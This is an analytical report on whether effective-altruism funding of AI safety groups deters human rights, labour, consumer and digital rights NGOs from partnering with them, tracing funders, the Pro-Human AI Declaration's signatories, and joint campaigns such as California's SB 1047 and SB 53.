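# Effective altruism funding ties as a barrier to partnership between AI safety groups and established NGOs

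## Who pays for AI safety groups, and why partners might care

AI safety groups are organisations whose main purpose is to reduce the risk of catastrophe or human extinction from advanced AI. Some do technical research. Others campaign by lobbying legislators, organising open letters or holding protests. The campaigning groups have reason to seek allies among established NGOs, which could bring a public base that a young campaign lacks. Established NGOs here are human rights, digital rights, consumer, labour, environmental and other progressive organisations, including unions, that had their own standing and their own members or donors before they took up AI risk. Much of the campaigners' money comes from the effective altruism movement, technology billionaires and people who grew rich on cryptocurrency, and this may plausibly put partners off. Whether it does depends first on who funds which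 group, and that varies more than the label "EA-funded" implies.

### Effective altruism and longtermism

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with money and time. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. Adherents choose a cause before they choose a charity, asking how many individuals a problem affects and how badly, how little funding it already gets, and how much good additional funding would do. Malaria nets, which do well on that test, were the movement's standard example for years. Many adherents concluded that AI risk also does well, since they thought advanced AI might kill everyone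 and saw few donors working on it. The movement has no leader, and the Centre for Effective Altruism supports it without directing it. In a 2024 survey that Forlini cites, 70% of members placed themselves on the left, so any divide between them and progressive NGOs is not simply one of left versus right.

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most heavily, in decisions made now. Longtermists argue that a life counts the same whenever someone lives it, that far more people may live in the future than are alive today, and that present choices can change whether those people live at all. If ten trillion people could still be born, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would save ten million lives in expectation, more than almost any present-day charity could hope to save. Critics dispute each premise and the arithmetic. Not everyone in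 EA is a longtermist, and people can worry about AI without being one, because a disaster within the next decade would kill people who are already alive. But longtermism helped to make AI a leading cause for EA donors, and a partner who rejects the philosophy may be wary of their grants.

### The funders

The largest funder of AI safety groups is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana. It gives on the advice of Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. The grantmaker began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). By the time it changed its name, it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

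The organisation changed its name partly because of this dependence. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), for most of its history the organisation worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", and outsiders treated the two as one. It wanted a name that would show other donors they were welcome. It also cited confusion with better-known organisations, but did not list distance from effective altruism among its reasons. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that other donors provided over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed in 2025, which leaves roughly four-fifths from Good Ventures.

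Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype, comes second on most lists of AI safety funders. Tallinn funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which dates from 2019. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes it as a "virtual fund" that organises grant processes. Most of its grants go to reducing extinction risk from AI, and Tallinn's own priorities include efforts to restrict the technology. Whether this counts as EA money is a judgement call. Tallinn's concerns overlap heavily with the movement's, but Tallinn's fortune and grant process are separate from Moskovitz's.

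The FTX Future Fund was the grantmaking arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business. It opened in February 2022 and closed that November, when FTX failed. Bankman-Fried had been the public face of effective altruism, and the fund had backed AI safety work among other causes, so the failure damaged the movement's reputation and reduced its funding.

Staff of the AI companies are the newest source of funding. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, counts the OpenAI Foundation and employees of the leading AI laboratories among the field's funders, and suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes also depend heavily on AI. Far more money may follow. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That projection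 covers giving to every cause and assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would list their shares, which Anthropic has since done. For a prospective partner, money from AI company staff raises a conflict-of-interest question more directly than a Facebook fortune does.

### Who funds which group

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, organised the main open letters on AI risk, so it is the AI safety group that an established NGO is most likely to have heard from. Its money has come mainly from two donors who made their fortunes in technology. Elon Musk gave $10 million for a research programme, announced in January 2015 (Galef, 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*). Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, made a much larger gift in 2021, which FLI's *Finances* page describes as "unconditional" and says serves partly as an endowment. The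 page also reports more than 1,800 donations since FLI's early days and says that it does not accept money from Big Tech.

Estimates of Buterin's gift differ. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* values it at $665.8 million. BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute* says FLI converted the tokens into around $500 million, though Buterin had expected it to sell only $10–25 million worth. BingX is a cryptocurrency exchange, and its news item is a weak source. The first figure probably reflects the tokens' price on the day of the gift, and the second what FLI received for them. Either amount is far larger than FLI's other funding. InfluenceWatch reports that FLI took in only $624,714 in 2023, $600,000 of it from one person, and covered most of its remaining costs from Buterin's donation.

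EA institutions have given FLI little by comparison. *Future of Life Institute*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy and $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which together are less than half of one per cent of the lower estimate of Buterin's gift. An NGO that declines to work with FLI because it is "EA-funded" has its facts wrong, though it could object on firmer ground to cryptocurrency wealth or to Musk. Buterin, the main donor, does not steer the institute either. His gift was unconditional, so he can do little more than voice disagreement. Ergin's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Concerns Over FLI’s Shift In Strategy* reports that he has publicly disagreed with FLI's turn towards political action and regulation.

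The label fits the Center for AI Safety much better. This San Francisco organisation published the one-sentence statement in 2023 that ranked extinction risk from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Open Philanthropy granted it roughly $10 million across 2022 and 2023, and Tallinn gave it about $1.1 million more through one round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

The campaigning groups have more mixed funding. Encode, which Sneha Revanur founded in 2020 while still at school, began by campaigning against risk-scoring algorithms in Californian courts. It has received money from both FLI and the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder. The EA label fits Encode poorly, since Omidyar also funds many of the digital rights organisations that might hesitate to join an AI safety campaign. PauseAI, a protest movement that Joep Meindertsma started in the Netherlands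 in 2023, appears to have relied largely on individual donors, some of them sympathetic to EA.

ControlAI campaigns from London for limits on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Americans for Responsible Innovation, led by former congressman Brad Carson, lobbies in Washington. A critic who calls either group EA-funded would need a grant record showing who paid and what share of the budget the grant covers, because the issues a group works on aren't evidence of who funds it.

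These differences in funding help anyone testing whether money affects partnerships. If every group had the same funder, nobody could tell whether a potential partner objected to the funder or to the cause. Partners also react to what they believe about a group's donors, and those beliefs can be wrong, so a group with hardly any EA money may still be harmed by the association.

### How much goes to AI

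EA donors support many causes besides AI, and how they divide their money is now disputed. *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, reports that nearly $490 million of Coefficient Giving's roughly $840 million in 2025 grants went to "long-term and existential risk", overwhelmingly AI safety, while about $150 million went to global health and development. Those amounts are about 58% and 18% of the total.

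The numbers come from the *EA Grants Database*, an independent website that gathers what funders publish about their grants. It lacks any grants that funders haven't published. An early user also found several months of Coefficient's grants missing, and the site's maker then fixed the problem. Coefficient's own total for 2025, over $1 billion, is at least $160 million higher than Jacobin's. Some of the difference may be grants that Coefficient had not published or that other donors made on its advice.

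The AI side of Jacobin's account nevertheless holds up. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* lists $351 million for technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025, of which Coefficient Giving says $157 million was for technical research. Biosecurity received another $65 million, bringing the total to $416 million. Grants for AI policy, which the $351 million does not appear to include, could account for much of the remainder.

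Jacobin's $150 million figure for global health is easier to misread. Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) reports more than $400 million in grants "to improve the lives of people and farm animals". That category is wider than global health and development, so the total does not contradict Jacobin's figure. But a reader who treats Jacobin's two numbers as a full account of Coefficient's grants will underestimate how much it spends on people and animals alive today.

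Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, says in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that for many years global health and development has received "much more money than AI". This is compatible with Jacobin's claim, which covers one grantmaker in one year, because Robinson is describing the whole movement over many years. A movement with a long record of giving to malaria charities can also have shifted towards AI recently.

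Coefficient's commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building were $168 million in 2024, doubled in 2025 and were on course to pass $1 billion in 2026, with $352 million committed in August alone. Its global health giving has also grown. Coefficient has now committed $4.5 billion over three years to programmes that GiveWell recommends (Reid 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*). Of that, $1 billion is for 2026, although by the end of November Coefficient had funded only about $373 million in GiveWell-recommended grants that year. An established NGO that looks up Coefficient today will find that it funds both causes on a similar scale.

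The biggest AI grants go to organisations that an NGO will probably never meet in a coalition. Coefficient Giving lists $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation; more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a research laboratory; and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. A headline total for AI safety is therefore a poor guide to how much reaches the groups that ask NGOs for signatures.

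### The funder's own view of the problem

Coefficient Giving itself argues in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that money is "less fungible" in policy work than in, say, delivering services, because a group's funding sources shape its position and its influence. Right-of-centre groups therefore benefit from donors who are recognisably right-of-centre, and groups working on European policy benefit from European donors.

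Coefficient also acknowledges that Good Ventures is a poor match for some of this work. Certain conservative groups that might do influential work on AI policy "may not be a good fit" for the foundation. Many of Coefficient's leading grantees also want to get only a minority of their income from any single source, such as Good Ventures. If a group limits the foundation to half its budget, each dollar it raises elsewhere lets it accept about one more from Good Ventures. For these reasons and others, including a general shortage of money in the field, Coefficient says the grants it can offer outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' own marginal spending on AI safety.

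There is reason to discount that last figure, since Coefficient was asking wealthy people to give. The rest is harder to discount. A grantmaker has little to gain from telling the public that its main donor's name can be a handicap, and grantees who limit their dependence on one donor give up easy money to do so. Coefficient's example is conservative groups, though, so the page supports the general point without showing that Good Ventures' money puts off human rights organisations or unions. Its reasoning about donors who match a group's political setting might even favour a left-leaning foundation with those groups.

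### What counts as partnership, and what would count as proof

"Working with" an AI safety group can mean very different things. Here partnership means any of four steps, in rising order of commitment:

1. signing the same statement;
2. campaigning jointly;
3. joining a standing coalition;
4. accepting a grant.

Signing an open letter takes an afternoon of a director's time and commits the signer to a text. A joint campaign takes staff and publicly links the two groups. Members of a standing coalition answer for each other's conduct over years, including conduct they did not foresee. A grant puts the funder's name in the NGO's accounts and may give the funder some influence over its budget. If funding ties deter partners, they should deter them least from signing a letter and most from accepting a grant, so an NGO can consistently sign an FLI letter and refuse an FLI grant.

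The claim to test is that established NGOs partner with AI safety groups less than they would if the same groups, with the same demands, had other donors. Finding few partnerships would not establish this, because an NGO may stay away for other reasons. It may think extinction is the wrong subject, have only one overworked person on technology policy, or never have been asked. Some partnerships could exist even if the claim is true, since other organisations may have dropped out unnoticed.

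The most direct evidence that funding ties prevent partnerships would be an organisation's statement that it declined to sign, join or accept something because of who funds it. Such statements are likely to be rare even if the motive is common, because an NGO can decline an invitation without giving a reason. A critic's essay against EA donors is weaker evidence, unless the critic speaks for an organisation that received an offer.

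An NGO's donation policy, which sets out whose money it accepts and on what conditions, could also be a barrier if it excludes the funders in question. But a ban on corporate gifts may not cover a private foundation, and a rule about accepting money need not stop the NGO from signing a joint letter with an AI safety group.

The remaining kind of evidence is a pattern of refusals that depends on a sponsor's funding rather than the topic. Suppose a digital rights organisation signs FLI's letter on autonomous weapons but not its letter on superintelligence. FLI's donors are the same in both cases, so the topic is the likelier reason. If the organisation refuses an FLI text on AI surveillance but signs a nearly identical one from a union, that points to the sponsor. Even then, FLI's reputation or past positions might explain the refusal just as well as its donors, so the best comparison would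 be between two groups with similar records and different donors.

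## Which established organisations have joined AI safety campaigns and which have not

Many established NGOs have signed statements or sponsored bills alongside AI safety groups, most prominently American unions, consumer groups and democracy groups. The big human rights organisations are largely missing, as are several leading digital rights groups. If funding ties deter partners, they deter only some of them. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, which FLI published on 4 March 2026, is the best record of who joined and who didn't.

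### The New Orleans meeting

FLI settled the declaration at a private gathering in New Orleans. Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), the opening of a press report that the institute reposted, describes about 90 political, community and thought leaders meeting in a Marriott hotel. None of them knew who the other guests were until they walked in. Church leaders sat beside union representatives, and progressives who had once drafted Bernie Sanders to run for president met media figures from Donald Trump's movement. The report dates the meeting to early January, but the event's own page, Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), gives 26–28 January and is the better source for the dates.

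That page also lists the attendees and their biographies. The AI safety groups present included the Center for AI Safety, PauseAI US, Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the field's oldest organisations. Attendees from established organisations included staff of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, Common Cause, Demand Progress, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the Roosevelt Institute, as well as the chief executive of the Omidyar Network and two people from the conservative Heritage Foundation. Anyone who read the biographies could have learned something about the field's funding, because Tyler John of the Effective Institutions Project names Good Ventures and the Musk Foundation among the donors John has advised.

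At least a dozen of the attendees worked for FLI. One was its "Labor Outreach and Coalition Builder", another was its liaison to American faith groups, and a third led its religious engagement. No FLI attendee had an equivalent title for human rights organisations. Many unions and religious bodies later signed, but most human rights organisations did not. Differences in recruitment effort could roughly explain this pattern even if no organisation cared about funding.

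According to FLI's press release, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), the text came out of several in-person workshops, and the coalition met in New Orleans to ratify it. The partners therefore had some hand in the principles, though FLI chose whom to invite and wrote the preamble itself.

### What the signatories agreed to

The declaration has 33 principles under five headings, which cover human control of AI, concentrated power, the effects of AI on everyday human life, personal liberty, and what AI companies should answer for. (Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) counts 34, probably because the New Orleans version includes one principle, on honesty about what AI systems can do, under two headings.)

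One of them, "No Superintelligence Race", would prohibit developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably. Others in the same group would require an off-switch for powerful systems and forbid designs that let an AI replicate itself, improve itself without human involvement, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. AI safety groups have made these demands for years.

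Most of the remaining principles would be familiar to a union or consumer group, even one that had never considered extinction risk. They include opposition to AI monopolies and government bailouts, sharing of the economic gains, and people's rights over their personal data. Companies would have to label AI-generated content and test chatbots for harm to users' mental health before release. Executives would face criminal penalties if they were responsible for prohibited systems aimed at children or for systems that caused catastrophic harm.

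A signature is therefore weak evidence that an organisation shares FLI's main concern. Signatories agree only "with the spirit" of the principles, so a teachers' union could sign because it supports the child protection clauses and merely tolerate the ban on superintelligence. But these organisations still signed a document that contains the ban, and their names appear on a list that FLI organised, next to groups that exist to prevent human extinction. An NGO that regarded AI safety money as disqualifying would have had an easy reason not to sign.

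### Who signed

More than 40 organisations backed the declaration on the day it was released, according to *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech* (2026), a news report. They included Public Citizen, the consumer group that Ralph Nader founded; the American Federation of Teachers; the actors' union SAG-AFTRA; and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to the main American federation of unions. Conservative and religious backers included the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

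In May 2026, the declaration's website, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), listed Common Cause, Protect Democracy, the Economic Security Project, the Tech Oversight Project and the Demand Progress Education Fund alongside ControlAI, Pause AI and Effective Altruism Estonia. Although Effective Altruism Estonia's name makes its link to the movement explicit, none of the established NGOs appears to have withdrawn over its inclusion.

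The May list did not include Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the ACLU, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Access Now or AlgorithmWatch. It also did not include the AI Now Institute or the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), two research organisations known for criticising the AI industry over present-day harms.

The People's AI Action Plan helps put these absences in context, because it shows which of the same organisations join AI coalitions that don't include AI safety groups. AI Now Institute announced the plan in July 2025 with more than 90 technology, labour, consumer, environmental and civil rights organisations, as a counterweight to the Trump administration's AI action plan. The coalition calls for good jobs, safe online spaces for children, affordable clean energy and protection from technology monopolies, and opposes an AI policy written "by and for tech billionaires".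 FLI, ControlAI, PauseAI, Encode and the Center for AI Safety are not on the member list.

| Organisation | Type | Country | Pro-Human Declaration, by May 2026 | People's AI Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Citizen | Consumer | US | Signed | Member |
| Demand Progress Education Fund | Progressive advocacy | US | Signed | Member |
| Economic Security Project | Economic justice | US | Signed | Member |
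| Tech Oversight Project | Technology accountability | US | Signed | Member |
| Ekō | Online campaigning | International | Signed | Member |
| American Federation of Teachers | Union | US | Signed | Member |
| Common Cause | Democracy | US | Signed | Through a Californian project |
| Protect Democracy | Democracy | US | Signed | No |
| UltraViolet | Women's rights | US | Signed | No |
| Progressive Democrats of America | Political | US | Signed | No |
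| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Online harm | UK and US | Signed | No |
| Heat Initiative | Child safety | US | Signed | No |
| Center for AI and Digital Policy | Digital rights | US | Signed | No |
| SAG-AFTRA | Union | US | Signed | No |
| AFL-CIO Tech Institute | Union body | US | Signed | No |
| EPIC | Digital rights | US | Not listed | Member |
| AI Now Institute | Research and advocacy | US | Not listed | Member |
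| DAIR | Research | US | Not listed | Member |
| ACLU | Civil liberties | US | Not listed | No |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation | Digital rights | US | Not listed | No |
| Human Rights Watch | Human rights | US | Not listed | No |
| Roosevelt Institute | Progressive think tank | US | Not listed | No |
| Amnesty International | Human rights | UK | Not listed | No |
| Access Now | Digital rights | International | Not listed | No |
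| AlgorithmWatch | Digital rights | Germany | Not listed | No |

These 25 are a selection of well-known names, so the proportions mean little, but the overlap between the two efforts is more useful. Six organisations joined both, and Common Cause was involved in both. Their criticism of technology billionaires did not stop them from signing a declaration from an institute with a cryptocurrency endowment.

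Seven organisations, including nearly all the large human rights and civil liberties groups, joined neither the People's AI Action Plan nor FLI's list. This considerably weakens the case for a funding barrier. If the ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation had joined only the Action Plan, FLI's sponsorship would be an obvious possible explanation, but they stayed out of both, although both are American and work on AI policy. Large organisations with their own lawyers and policy positions may gain less from a joint statement than small ones do. Geography is enough to explain other absences, because both efforts were aimed mainly at American politics and AlgorithmWatch, for example, is based in Berlin.

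The remaining three organisations, EPIC, AI Now and DAIR, joined the People's AI Action Plan coalition, which had no AI safety groups, but not the declaration's coalition, which did. A funding barrier would produce this pattern. The same pattern would appear if the three organisations objected to the subject, since the declaration calls for a ban on superintelligence and the plan does not mention it. The two lists alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

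### What an absence can mean

FLI has not published a list of the organisations it asked, so an organisation whose name is missing may have refused, not answered or never been invited. AlgorithmWatch has publicly criticised longtermism, which gives some idea of how it might have replied, but there is no similar evidence for most of the others.

The ACLU, EPIC, the Roosevelt Institute and the Heritage Foundation all had staff at the New Orleans meeting, but none was on the May list. These organisations must have known about the declaration, and their staff were willing to spend up to three days at an FLI event, so association with the institute was not taboo for them. The ACLU's attendee, Ranya Ahmed, runs its analytics department and sits on a board of Amnesty International, so Amnesty had at least an informal connection to the process.

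Heritage, a conservative think tank with no stake in quarrels between progressives and effective altruists, also sent people but did not appear among the signatories. Organisations of all kinds evidently attend without signing. A head of analytics cannot commit the ACLU to 33 policy positions, and a large organisation may take months to approve a text or may object to a single clause. EPIC's attendee, Calli Schroeder, describes a focus on how AI systems "as they currently exist" affect people, which suggests a difference over subject matter more than over donors. Some guests may also have been unwilling to sign alongside Steve Bannon.

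Some people signed the declaration although their organisations did not. Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded AI Now and now leads the Signal Foundation, endorsed it individually, as did the directors of Tech Justice Law and Open MIC, two groups that belong to the People's AI Action Plan. Whittaker's endorsement does not commit AI Now to anything, but it shows that one of the AI industry's sharpest critics can accept FLI as a convener.

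### Why the totals are unreliable

Anyone can sign the declaration through Ekō's public sign-up page, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which asks only for a name, an email address and a country. The Future of Life Institute says it does screen signatures on its open letters, by verifying email addresses, filtering out spam and duplicates, and having a member of staff review them. It describes signatories as "verified" only if it has contacted them directly or they have announced their signature in public.

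Many questionable entries still get through on the declaration's own site. One Brazilian professor appears three times among the individual endorsers, along with more than a dozen staff and students from the same university, which suggests that a colleague recruited them. Another endorser gives "Human Being" as a job title and "Humanity" as an employer. Many of the founders and chief executives on the list seem to run businesses with no other staff. Organisations can also be counted twice. Common Cause and its Californian branch have separate entries, and FLI's press release names Progressive Democrats of America twice in one sentence.

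A signatory's affiliation also does not show that the employer supports the declaration. Employees of Google, Meta and Waymo endorsed it and gave their employers' names, but that does not mean Google wants its executives to face criminal penalties. The signature of an international lawyer at the Norwegian Centre for Human Rights likewise does not establish the Centre's position.

A campaign's total number of supporters is very weak evidence of partnership with established organisations. Ten unions and NGOs with members and reputations to lose would be better evidence than several hundred names from a web form. It also matters which body signed. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, for example, is a different body from the AFL-CIO, whose member unions might have taken far longer to agree on a position about superintelligence.

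### From signatures to joint work

Ekō, a campaigning organisation that reports 23 million members worldwide, has gone further than signing. Its executive director, Emma Ruby-Sachs, attended the New Orleans meeting, and the declaration's organisers then asked Ekō to help turn the declaration into the largest public campaign on AI in history. Ekō collects signatures from its own members, and the organisers have promised to deliver them to policymakers and company executives around the world. This is joint campaigning, the second of the four steps of partnership, and it could damage Ekō's relationship with its members if the alliance goes wrong.

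Ekō opens its appeal to those members by attacking billionaires "like Elon Musk and Sam Altman" for treating the world as a laboratory. A $10 million gift from Musk funded FLI's first research programme. Either Ekō didn't know this, or it decided that an eleven-year-old gift from a man FLI now campaigns against was no reason to avoid FLI. Both possibilities count against the idea that progressive campaigners investigate a group's donors and refuse to work with it because of them.

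The third step is a standing coalition, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which describes itself as more than 50 organisations on four continents that will coordinate AI policy, develop campaign messages and work with countries other than the United States and China. Its founders include Anthony Aguirre, who heads FLI, and Frank McCourt, the businessman behind Project Liberty, which campaigns for people to control their own data. The steering committee's members include FLI, the Omidyar Network and the Canadian research institute Mila. Lara Galinsky, who attended the New Orleans meeting for Project Liberty, is now the coalition's executive director, so the meeting seems to have produced working relationships as well as a text.

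The members include the Atlantic Council, Aspen Digital, an AI governance group at the University of Oxford, AI Safety Asia and Americans for Responsible Innovation. They are mostly think tanks and specialist AI groups, without dues-paying public members. The Omidyar Network, which funds many digital rights organisations, sits on the steering committee and so has agreed to share responsibility for a coalition with FLI. This suggests that progressive funders do not widely consider FLI's money unacceptable, since Omidyar would be among the first to know if they did.

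### The Statement on Superintelligence

The declaration's most contentious principle came from an earlier FLI campaign, the Statement on Superintelligence, which Reuters' *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025) reported on 22 October 2025. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) gives the statement's text, a single sentence calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in. The declaration repeats both conditions nearly word for word.

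FLI sought out famous individuals for this statement. The first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, Prince Harry and Meghan, the actor Stephen Fry and the broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. Ekō ran a parallel petition through which the public, and Ekō's members in particular, could support the same demand.

Two of the signatories, Mary Robinson and Beatrice Fihn, matter for relations with human rights organisations. Robinson was president of Ireland and then the United Nations' High Commissioner for Human Rights. In a comment for the launch, she praised what AI could do for human rights and equality, but warned that the pursuit of superintelligence threatened "the very foundations of our common humanity". Fihn, who later attended the New Orleans meeting, led the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, an alliance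 of NGOs that won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017. Both have spent their careers among the organisations missing from FLI's lists, so their signatures make it hard to argue that a commitment to human rights is itself incompatible with joining an FLI campaign.

However, signing was easier for individuals than it would be for an institution. Robinson, for example, needs no board's approval and has no donors who might complain. An organisation that signed the one-sentence call to ban superintelligence would be taking a position only on superintelligence. The declaration, which unions and consumer groups did sign, covered 33 principles. FLI had the same donors in October as in March, so it may well have gained its institutional partners by widening the subject.

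### The bill to ban superintelligence

Established organisations can also support a ban without working with an AI safety group. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, is leading the bill in the House.

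The bill goes much further than FLI's statement. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as a system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. A system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity would also count. The ban would be permanent, whereas FLI's statement would lift its ban once two conditions were met. All advanced AI development would pause until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the summary calls "the corporate death penalty".

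The politicians' announcement and summary name no endorsing organisations, so evidence of endorsements has to come from the organisations themselves. The most interesting evidence is *Congress*, a petition from the American environmental group Food & Water Watch, which asks people to tell their representatives to pass the bill. It argues, as AI safety groups do, that Congress should ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI because top AI scientists put the chance that AI wipes out humanity above 10%. Food & Water Watch paid to place the petition on Daily Kos, a progressive news site, which says that carrying it is not an endorsement.

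Food & Water Watch, an environmental NGO, has spent its own money on an argument about human extinction. That is a stronger commitment than signing a letter, and it contradicts the common assumption that progressive organisations find extinction too speculative or too remote from their members' lives to campaign on. It is still unclear whether Food & Water Watch would accept FLI as a partner. The bill came from two progressive politicians whom its supporters already trusted, which might have removed an objection that an AI safety group would have faced.

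The Alliance for Secure AI, an AI safety group that signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, held back from supporting the bill by Casar and Sanders to ban superintelligence. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the group's chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but said that a "more measured approach" was needed. The bill's broad definition may be part of the reason, since a law that banned any AI matching human performance could cover models already in use. OpenAI released its model Astra on the day that Sanders announced the bill, and Axios reports that the company's president thought Astra might already qualify as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as a human at all kinds of tasks.

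On this bill, the environmental group was bolder than the AI safety group, and their disagreement had no visible connection to either group's donors.

### Two Californian bills

In California an organisation can officially sponsor a bill, which means it helps write the text, finds supporters and lobbies for it until the governor decides. Sponsors of the same bill work together for months. AI safety groups and an established organisation sponsored two bills together, both by the state senator Scott Wiener.

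The first, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to test whether the models could cause mass casualties or other catastrophic damage, and to take precautions against it. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety sponsored the bill in 2024, along with Encode and the Californian lobbying arm of the Economic Security Project, an organisation best known for promoting guaranteed income. SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it, but he vetoed it that September.

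This case is the strongest evidence against the claim that EA money keeps progressive partners away. The Center for AI Safety had recently received large grants from Open Philanthropy, and FTX had failed less than two years earlier. The bill dealt with catastrophic risk and offered little to anyone who cared only about jobs or discrimination. The Economic Security Project's affiliate still co-sponsored it, and the National Organization for Women, which joined the People's AI Action Plan a year later, publicly supported it.

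The partnership continued after the first bill failed. In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, a narrower bill that requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and refrain from punishing whistleblowers. Encode and the Economic Security Project's affiliate again sponsored the bill, joined by the Secure AI Project, a policy group that works on catastrophic risk. Newsom signed it in September 2025. An organisation harmed by its association with AI safety groups in the first campaign would probably not have joined the second.

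Teri Olle, who leads that affiliate, was at the New Orleans meeting the following January. Her organisation's concern about AI is mainly economic, and her biography for the meeting includes the questions of who decides the technology's future, who benefits from it and who bears the risks. The two sides are allied because both want state regulation, and neither had to adopt the other's philosophy. This partnership does not prove that other organisations were willing to join, since Wiener and the sponsors may have approached several others before they found this one.

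### Separate coalitions with overlapping aims

Some established organisations have campaigned on AI while keeping their distance from the AI safety agenda or openly criticising it. In October 2023, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data, coordinated the letter. The signatories called the summit a missed opportunity. They complained that the organisers had marginalised workers and affected communities and concentrated on remote "existential risks" from systems built by the same companies that wanted to shape the rules. They asked for attention to people losing their jobs because of an algorithm's decision or living under predictive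 policing.

Amnesty International signed that letter, so it does join broad coalitions on AI when the subject suits it. Its absence from the Pro-Human AI Declaration is therefore somewhat more informative than the ACLU's. But the letter's signatories objected to the summit's agenda and guest list and did not mention effective altruism or its donors, even though FTX had failed less than a year before and critics of the movement were then easy to find.

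The AFL-CIO also signed the 2023 letter. Its Tech Institute attended the New Orleans meeting and signed a declaration that included a ban on superintelligence. In under two and a half years, part of the labour movement had therefore gone from criticising the attention paid to existential risk to joining the people who had demanded it. FLI's endowment came from Buterin throughout, but the technology had changed and the declaration, unlike earlier texts, addressed workers.

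The fight over state AI laws has produced the largest coalitions of established organisations. Congress and the Trump administration have repeatedly tried to stop states from regulating AI, and the Senate rejected one attempt by 99 votes to 1 in 2025. When the president turned to an executive order that December, the Lawyers' Committee published a joint statement by leading civil rights organisations. They argued that the order would take away states' power to protect people, disproportionately Black people and other people of colour, from discriminatory and unsafe AI products.

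In June 2026, more than 130 groups joined a letter organised by Demand Progress against a new bill to override state AI laws, according to Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*. The signatories included the Service Employees International Union, the Consumer Federation of America, the Center for Biological Diversity, Public Citizen, Common Cause and the lobbying arm of UltraViolet. The last three have links to the Pro-Human AI Declaration. AI safety groups also want the bill to fail, because a federal override could void SB 53.

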